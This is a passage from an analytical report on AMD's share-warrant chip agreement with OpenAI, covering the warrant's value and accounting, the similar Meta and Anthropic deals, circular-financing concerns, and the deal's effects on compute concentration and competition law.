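| $200 (for illustration) | $32 billion | $5.3 billion | 28% | 53% |
| $454 (late November 2026) | $72.6 billion | $12.1 billion | 64% | 121% |
| $484 (3 November 2026) | $77.4 billion | $12.9 billion | 68% | 129% |
| $600 (last target) | $96 billion | $16 billion | 84% | 160% |

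The warrant is in effect a discount, because OpenAI gets back, in shares, a large part of what it or its suppliers pay for the chips. On the lower revenue estimate, it would get back more than the whole price. AMD and OpenAI also agreed to report the warrant to the tax authorities as a "sales discount or allowance".

The warrant differs from an ordinary price cut because AMD still collects the full price in cash. Its shareholders bear the cost by owning a smaller part of the company, and the cost is high only when their shares have risen sharply. If AMD's share price rose from $200 to $600, the 1.63 billion existing shares would gain $652 billion in value, far more than the $96 billion that would go to OpenAI.

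The cost also looks much smaller when measured in earnings. In the announcement, AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, predicted that the deal would be "highly accretive" to adjusted earnings per share, meaning it would raise them. This is plausible. OpenAI's shares would increase AMD's share count by 9.8%, so profit would have to grow by as much to keep earnings per share level. At the profit rate of the third quarter of 2026, that is about $1.4 billion a year. Sales of 1.4 gigawatts a year would bring in at least $14 billion, so a profit margin of about 10% would be enough.

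The two calculations give such different impressions because AMD's shares are expensive. In early November they traded at nearly 60 times annual adjusted earnings, so each dollar of stock AMD gave away cost the other shareholders less than two cents of yearly earnings. If that valuation is justified, the warrant is a very large discount, but if it is inflated, AMD is paying OpenAI with overpriced shares.

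### Deliveries and accounts so far

Neither company has published how much of the first gigawatt AMD has delivered. AMD said on its earnings call that volume production was still in its early stages, according to a Chinese translation in 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), so the racks OpenAI had online by early November were probably a small fraction of a gigawatt.

No shares had vested or become exercisable by 26 September 2026, according to AMD's quarterly filing, as reported in International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026). AMD expects to say more about the timing during 2027. The first tranche is unlikely to vest before then because it depends on a full gigawatt of deliveries.

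The warrants have nevertheless begun to reduce AMD's reported profit. In the third quarter of 2026, AMD recorded a noncash charge of $1,097 million for OpenAI's and Meta's warrants together, its first for either. The charge lowered earnings under standard US accounting rules by 66 cents per share, to $1.46. AMD's adjusted earnings, which exclude the charge, were $2.09 per share. That is only 63 cents higher, so AMD's other adjustments must have lowered the adjusted figure by about 3 cents on balance.

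The charge appeared because deliveries had begun. AMD revalues the warrants every quarter, and their value depends mostly on its share price, as Colliander explains. Because the purchase price is only one cent, a $10 rise in AMD's share price adds up to $1.6 billion to the value of each full warrant. AMD has evidently recorded only a small part of the total so far, since the third-quarter charge was 0.7% of the $155 billion that the 320 million shares were worth on 3 November. Hu told analysts to expect larger revaluations in coming quarters.

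A rising share price therefore lowers AMD's reported profit. Adjusted earnings avoid this distortion, but they include the sales that the warrants helped to win and leave out this part of their cost.

### The agreements with Meta and Anthropic

Meta signed a nearly identical agreement in February 2026. It can also earn 160 million shares at one cent each by buying six gigawatts. The last tranche has a $600 share-price target, and Meta must meet further conditions before exercise. Some details differ, according to the terms Boardroom Alpha reproduces from AMD's filing. Meta's first tranche vests when AMD ships the first gigawatt, while OpenAI's vests after delivery. Third-party purchases count for Meta only if they are for its "sole benefit", and AMD's summary of the OpenAI warrant doesn't include that limit. Meta will also get a custom version of AMD's GPU for its own workloads.

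In October AMD also pledged $1 billion in cash to Meta's share sale, on top of $3 billion from Nvidia, according to Dina (2026) in *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running*.

AMD's July 2026 agreement with Anthropic covers two gigawatts. AMD is to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic in return for a stake, instead of giving it a right to AMD shares. The investment is at most $2.5 billion per gigawatt, compared with about $12 billion per gigawatt for OpenAI's warrant at late-November prices. The terms may differ because AMD's bargaining position had improved by the time Helios was ready to launch, or because Anthropic preferred cash.

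AMD could lose the money it invested in Anthropic if Anthropic fails. The warrants don't expose AMD to that risk. If OpenAI stops buying chips, it stops earning shares, and AMD has lent it nothing.

### Is this circular financing?

Critics see these deals as signs of a circular AI economy, in which the same companies are each other's customers, suppliers and investors. AMD isn't alone in this. Colliander lists two similar cases: the chipmaker Cerebras has given OpenAI warrants in connection with a $20 billion commitment, and Marvell has given Google a right to buy $12.2 billion of its shares. Applied to AMD, the objection has three premises and a conclusion:

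1. AMD gives customers something very valuable for buying its chips.
2. Customers can use it to pay for more chips.
3. The orders raise AMD's share price, which makes the gift more valuable.
4. AMD's sales therefore overstate how much customers really want its chips.

AMD clearly gives its customers something valuable. The warrant is an inducement, according to its text, and at November's share prices it was worth well over half of the likely revenue.

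It is less clear whether customers will spend this value on chips. OpenAI has to find the money for the first gigawatt elsewhere, because it earns no shares until AMD has delivered that full gigawatt. After that, it could sell shares to help pay for more chips. With equal tranches and a share price of $454, the first block would raise about $12 billion, almost two-thirds of the price of the next gigawatt of racks. This money matters much more to OpenAI, which depends heavily on outside investors, than to Meta. When Meta sold $25 billion of common stock in October, investors asked for about five times as many shares as were on offer, so it hardly needed AMD's $1 billion.

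AMD's shares jumped when it announced the OpenAI deal, which immediately made the warrant more valuable. When the shares fell from around $540 on 4 November to around $454 on 24 November, OpenAI's warrant lost almost $14 billion in value. If the shares fall far enough, later tranches will miss their price targets and the warrant will give OpenAI little incentive to buy, probably just when AMD needs the orders most. This seems a more serious problem than the circularity itself.

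But these premises alone don't support the conclusion about demand, which depends on how many chips customers would have bought without the shares. Bob O'Donnell, chief analyst at Technalysis Research, told Reuters that the incentives probably helped some sales, but the pent-up need for a serious alternative to Nvidia was more important. AMD's management also told investors in November that demand exceeds supply. Microsoft and Oracle have Helios racks online too, and the warrant charge covers neither of them. Oracle is weaker evidence, though, because it rents computing capacity to OpenAI and could be buying on its behalf.

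In the announcement, Su called the partnership "a true win-win", and the companies described the warrant as a way to "align strategic interests". These statements explain why both sides like the deal, but not why AMD has to give away shares instead of selling the chips at full price if demand is that strong.

Timing is a better explanation. In October 2025 OpenAI was committing to AMD's first rack-scale system, which was unproven, and OpenAI's engineers would help AMD improve it. A large customer could reasonably demand payment for going first. This argument is weaker for Meta, which got the same number of shares four months later, though it too signed before Helios was finished.

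On this evidence, the sales are real, but AMD's revenue overstates the price that OpenAI and Meta are effectively paying. OpenAI can apparently stop buying after the first gigawatt, and its orders from then on will make it clearer how much of the demand depends on the shares. An order placed while AMD's share price was too low for the next tranche to vest would be good evidence that OpenAI wants the chips even without the shares.

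## What the agreement does to compute concentration

Compute concentration is the degree to which a few parties design, make, buy or control the chips that AI runs on. If OpenAI buys from AMD instead of Nvidia, the agreement can lower concentration among designers by reducing Nvidia's share. It can leave concentration among manufacturers unchanged, because the same company makes both firms' chips, and raise it among buyers, because the chips still go to one very large customer. The agreement also gives OpenAI a possible stake in AMD.

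### Who designs the chips

Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of all AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. To compare chips, Epoch AI divides each one's peak 8-bit speed by that of Nvidia's older H100 and gives the result in "H100-equivalents". By this measure, an MI455X equals about ten H100s.

The most recent breakdown by designer covers the fourth quarter of 2025. The shipment figures in the table come from Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which uses the same unit.

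| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped | Share | Share squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.6% | 4,298 |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% | 467 |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% | 25 |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% | 24 |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% | 9 |
| Total | 4,515,000 | 100% | 4,823 |

The last column gives the Herfindahl index, the usual measure of market concentration. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal companies score 1,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal companies that would produce the same score, which here is 2.1.

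AMD could supply a little over 9% of the AI compute shipped in 2027. Its customers plan to install roughly 3 gigawatts that year, which is about 7.8 million H100-equivalents at 259,000 MI455X per gigawatt. New capacity across the industry has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that continues, the whole industry will ship about 83 million H100-equivalents in 2027.

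Suppose AMD's share doubles from 5% to 10%. If all five percentage points come from Nvidia, the index falls from 4,823 to 4,267, making the market as concentrated as one with 2.3 equal-sized companies instead of 2.1. If they come from Google, the index falls only to 4,707. If Amazon and Huawei lose 2.5 points each, it rises slightly, to 4,871. In every case, the market would remain far above the guidelines' threshold.

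Google probably affects compute concentration more than AMD does. It shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of its TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second (You, 2026, *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*). AMD's customers plan to install about that much in an average quarter of 2027. Google's share of the industry's total may not have risen since late 2025, though, because that total probably also doubled in those nine months.

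The table also understates Nvidia's share of the chips that anyone could buy, because Google and Amazon long kept theirs for their own data centers. Counting only Nvidia and AMD, Nvidia had 93% and AMD 7%, and the index was 8,680. But Google has begun selling TPUs to outside customers, and Oracle will rent them out from 2027, according to *Google's TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic* (Parekh, 2026). Parekh puts Anthropic's TPU-related commitments at roughly $400 billion.

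All these shares are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a 90% interval spanning a factor of about two, and peak speed is only a proxy for useful work.

AMD's data-center revenue, $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, is an even worse guide to its share because it includes ordinary server processors, as TechSpot's *AMD posts record $13.4 billion revenue as AI boom fuels explosive growth* (2026) notes. This revenue grew 97% in a year, but Lisa Su said server sales more than doubled, according to Kovar, so the rest, mostly GPUs, must have grown by less than 97%. This fits Morgan's view in *AMD Catches The Agentic AI Wave And Will Ride It Up Masterfully* (2026) that AMD might not be taking any AI-system share from Nvidia, though he wrote before AMD reported volume shipments of the MI455X. AMD expects processor revenue to roughly double again in 2027, according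 to 东方财富网, so the combined figure will stay hard to interpret.

### Who makes the chips and their memory

TSMC manufactures the main dies for both AMD and Nvidia. According to Epoch AI, it also makes Google's TPUs, which Google orders through the chip company Broadcom. AMD, Nvidia and Google shipped 92% of the computing power in the table, so the Herfindahl index for manufacturing is at least 8,500. The index doesn't change when AMD takes a sale from Nvidia.

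The chips also share two other scarce inputs, high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins memory to the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of the memory, and TSMC does most of the packaging.

Supply was still tight in late 2026. When an analyst asked in November whether AMD could sell more if it had more components, Su said that AMD was working with suppliers to secure wafers, substrates, packaging and memory, according to Kovar. AMD has not published how much of each it has reserved, so outsiders can't tell which of them limits AMD most. Memory is also scarce outside AI. Su blamed higher memory and component costs for weak PC sales, and AMD is planning for PC shipments to fall by a double-digit percentage in 2027.

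If memory is the tightest limit, moving it from Nvidia to AMD would mean fewer GPUs worldwide and about 23% less peak FP8 arithmetic from that memory. An MI455X uses twelve 36 GB stacks, while the 288 GB on Nvidia's Rubin GPU would fill eight. So 24 stacks are enough for two MI455X, with about 40 petaflops of peak FP8 arithmetic between them, or three Rubin GPUs, with about 52. The loss would be smaller for models that need the extra memory. The cheaper MI450X avoids the problem because it uses only eight stacks.

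In the short run, AMD's orders mostly affect which chip designer gets the factories' output. Over several years, large orders could persuade manufacturers to build more capacity, but Nvidia's orders do that too.

### Who buys and controls the chips

AMD's agreements with OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic provide for 14 gigawatts, which would take nearly five years to deliver at the 2027 rate of roughly 3 gigawatts a year. AMD will probably deliver more per year after that, and OpenAI has made a binding commitment to buy only one of its six gigawatts. But if OpenAI and Meta each bought 1.4 gigawatts a year, the pace OpenAI needs to earn all its shares, they would take 2.8 of the 3 gigawatts, leaving little for Anthropic, Microsoft and Oracle.

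The early deliveries may be slower than this. If OpenAI and Meta each received only the gigawatt that their first tranche requires, about one gigawatt, or some 259,000 GPUs, would be left for everyone else in 2027. Even this may not be available to a new customer, because AMD plans its deliveries jointly with existing customers. Su told analysts that "we know where the GPUs are going", down to the data center.

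Smaller buyers can also order from the server makers that sell Helios or rent from a cloud company. They may benefit, too, if buying from AMD leads OpenAI to buy fewer Nvidia chips, leaving more for others.

Ownership of AI chips was already becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It also attributes most of AMD's Instinct GPUs to Meta and Microsoft.

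OpenAI is not among the large owners of AI chips because it rents its compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main sources of compute. The AMD agreement may not change this. If Oracle buys the racks and OpenAI rents them for years, the statistics will count Oracle as the owner, but OpenAI will decide which models run on them. Oracle could still cut OpenAI off if it failed to pay, so both companies would have some control.

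The agreement covers much more computing power than OpenAI has now. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026 and OpenAI's share at about 1.7 million, or 8.5%. One gigawatt of MI455X accelerators provides about 2.6 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI's total in May. Six gigawatts would provide almost 16 million, although the world total will be many times larger by 2030.

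### OpenAI's other suppliers

AMD is one of several companies supplying OpenAI, and Nvidia is still by far the largest.

| Supplier | Size of the arrangement | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | About $600 billion of servers through 2030, according to its chief executive | Exclusive supplier of a planned site of up to 8 gigawatts in Ohio |
| Broadcom | 10 gigawatts, announced in October 2025 | First chip due in data centers by the end of 2026 |
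| AMD | Up to 6 gigawatts, of which 1 is binding | First Helios racks online |
| Cerebras | $20 billion | OpenAI holds warrants |
| Google | Not public | OpenAI plans to buy TPUs |

OpenAI's arrangement with Nvidia has changed most. In 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, but by early 2026 the plan had become a $30 billion equity stake (Tech Times, *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B*, 2026). In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's obligations for the Ohio site. The guarantee helps OpenAI lease the site from the developer SB Energy, and in return Nvidia will be the only chip supplier there (Hess, *Nvidia swaps credit support for exclusive chip sales*, 2026). The first 800 megawatts should be ready by 2028 (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project*, 2026).

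AMD could hardly have matched a guarantee of $105 billion, which is about two years of its total revenue at the third-quarter rate. Giving away shares let AMD compete for the order without lending OpenAI money or credit. But if OpenAI bought all six gigawatts at about $19 billion per gigawatt, it would spend about $114 billion with AMD, less than a fifth of the figure that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave for Nvidia.

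OpenAI has designed its own inference-only chip, Jalapeño, with Broadcom. OpenAI unveiled it in June 2026 and expects it to deliver substantially more performance per watt than current chips. Microsoft will be among the first companies to install it, according to ANI's *OpenAI, Broadcom Launch Jalapeno AI Chip for LLM Inference* (2026). If it works as well as OpenAI hopes, it will compete directly with AMD's GPUs for OpenAI's inference work, and OpenAI might not need the later gigawatts of AMD's GPUs. AMD would still sell server processors, because OpenAI chose them to run alongside Jalapeño.

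The plan to buy TPUs is the newest and least certain. Parekh relays an October 2026 report by The Information, which gave no financial terms. He also says OpenAI was advertising for an engineer to lead work on running its most advanced models on TPUs, so the plan seems serious.

### Who owns shares in whom

Nvidia owns part of OpenAI, and OpenAI may come to own 8.9% of AMD, Nvidia's main rival. The Meta and Anthropic deals add shareholdings that link AMD to two of OpenAI's competitors.

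The effect on OpenAI's behaviour would probably be modest. OpenAI would indirectly receive about nine cents of every dollar AMD earned, including on sales to those competitors, which would give it a slight reason to prefer AMD's chips and to want AMD to sell widely. The shares it has yet to earn are a much stronger incentive.

AMD's incentives are more of a concern for other buyers. In a shortage, AMD would have to choose between customers, and two of them could together own 16.4% of the company. OpenAI couldn't order AMD to favour it, but AMD already has a commercial reason to favour its largest customers, and would have more reason if they were also large shareholders.

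### Does a second supplier spread power over AI?

The case for the agreement as a check on concentrated power goes roughly as follows:

1. Nvidia designs about two-thirds of the world's new AI computing power, so it can charge high prices and influence who gets chips first.
2. Buyers can resist this only if they have a good alternative.
3. AMD needs large early orders to become that alternative, because they pay for its hardware and improve its software.
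4. The agreement with OpenAI provides such orders.
5. Other buyers can then use the improved products, so power over AI is spread more widely.

The Ohio agreement supports the first premise, since Nvidia used its financial strength to exclude other chips from a very large site. The third premise is also plausible, because a demanding customer finds faults in a new system that laboratory tests miss. Most of ROCm is open source, so the software improvements should reach other customers too.

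The claim that buyers need an alternative from AMD in particular is weaker, because Google already offers one. According to Parekh, Nvidia responded when OpenAI began renting TPUs in 2025, and a new deal between the two companies followed. This suggests that a credible threat to switch can improve a buyer's terms even if the buyer switches little. However, a university or start-up can't make the same threat as OpenAI.

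The weakest step in the argument is the last, which assumes that power over chip design is the same as power over AI. A designer can raise prices and delay deliveries, but the company running the chips decides what to train and who may use the result. If AMD sells mostly to companies that already have a great deal of computing power, more competition between designers will make those companies less dependent on Nvidia but give everyone else little more control. That competition is still useful because it prevents one company from holding up the whole industry, and cheaper AI coding agents for porting software make switching suppliers more practical every year.

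### Do such deals entrench a few laboratories?

The opposite argument starts from the shortage:

1. Building the most capable AI models takes enormous amounts of computing power.
2. Factories can't make enough chips for everyone who wants them.
3. A few laboratories have reserved much of the supply years ahead, on terms that smaller buyers can't get.
4. Competitors therefore wait longer and pay more.
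5. The laboratories with more chips build better models, earn more and can reserve still more chips.

Epoch AI's estimates are a good objection to the third premise as it stands. If OpenAI used only 8.5% of the world's AI computing power in May 2026, most of the supply went elsewhere, including to recommendation systems and ordinary cloud customers. But the share could rise quickly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while new global capacity grows about 2.5-fold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

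OpenAI's better terms are easier to establish. At November's share prices, the warrant could return to OpenAI well over half of what it pays for the chips, and nobody has reported AMD offering small customers anything similar. If AMD's share price stays high enough for the warrant to vest, a start-up buying the same GPUs at full price would have much higher costs than OpenAI.

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic compete with each other, so separate supplies of computing power for all three are better than one laboratory with a large lead. This limits the last premise, but separate supplies for those three don't help a fourth laboratory that wants to enter. More efficient algorithms might help it, because they reduce the computing power needed to match a given model, though the leading laboratories can use them too.

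The entrenchment argument seems stronger for the next two or three years, while chips are scarce and AMD's largest customers get them first. The competition argument becomes stronger if supply catches up with demand, because AMD would then have to look for customers beyond the few that now take most of its output.

### Oversight and competition law

A market with more chip suppliers could be harder to oversee. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that computing power is a practical target for regulation partly because its supply chain is concentrated. A government that wants to count chips or require a way to check their location has to deal with only a few companies. Each additional chip designer adds another set of hardware and firmware to inspect.

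AMD adds little to this difficulty. It is an established American company, US export controls already cover its advanced chips, and it depends on TSMC, as Nvidia does. A regulator could still track most chips through TSMC and the three memory makers. Custom designs such as Jalapeño are a bigger complication, because their owners may never sell them on an open market. A supplier with its own factories beyond US controls would be an even bigger one.

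Some writers care more about which countries have the chips than about which companies do. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. From this point of view, the agreement changes little because it moves orders from one American chip designer to another. Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States.

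Competition authorities raised general concerns before AMD and OpenAI signed their agreement. In July 2024 the American, British and European authorities warned in a joint statement that a few companies might control key inputs such as specialised chips, and that partnerships could strengthen their position. In January 2025 staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of the partnerships that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had with OpenAI and Anthropic. The staff were concerned that such deals could make it costly for a laboratory to change supplier and could limit other companies' access to computing power. Two months later, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control.

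In those partnerships the supplier invested in the laboratory, but AMD's warrant lets OpenAI acquire shares in its supplier. A stake of 8.9% without a board seat is far from control, so merger law is unlikely to stop it. OpenAI may still have to notify the US authorities before it receives a large block of shares. American law exempts purely passive stakes of up to 10%, but OpenAI could find it hard to claim that exemption because it is one of AMD's largest customers and designs a competing chip.
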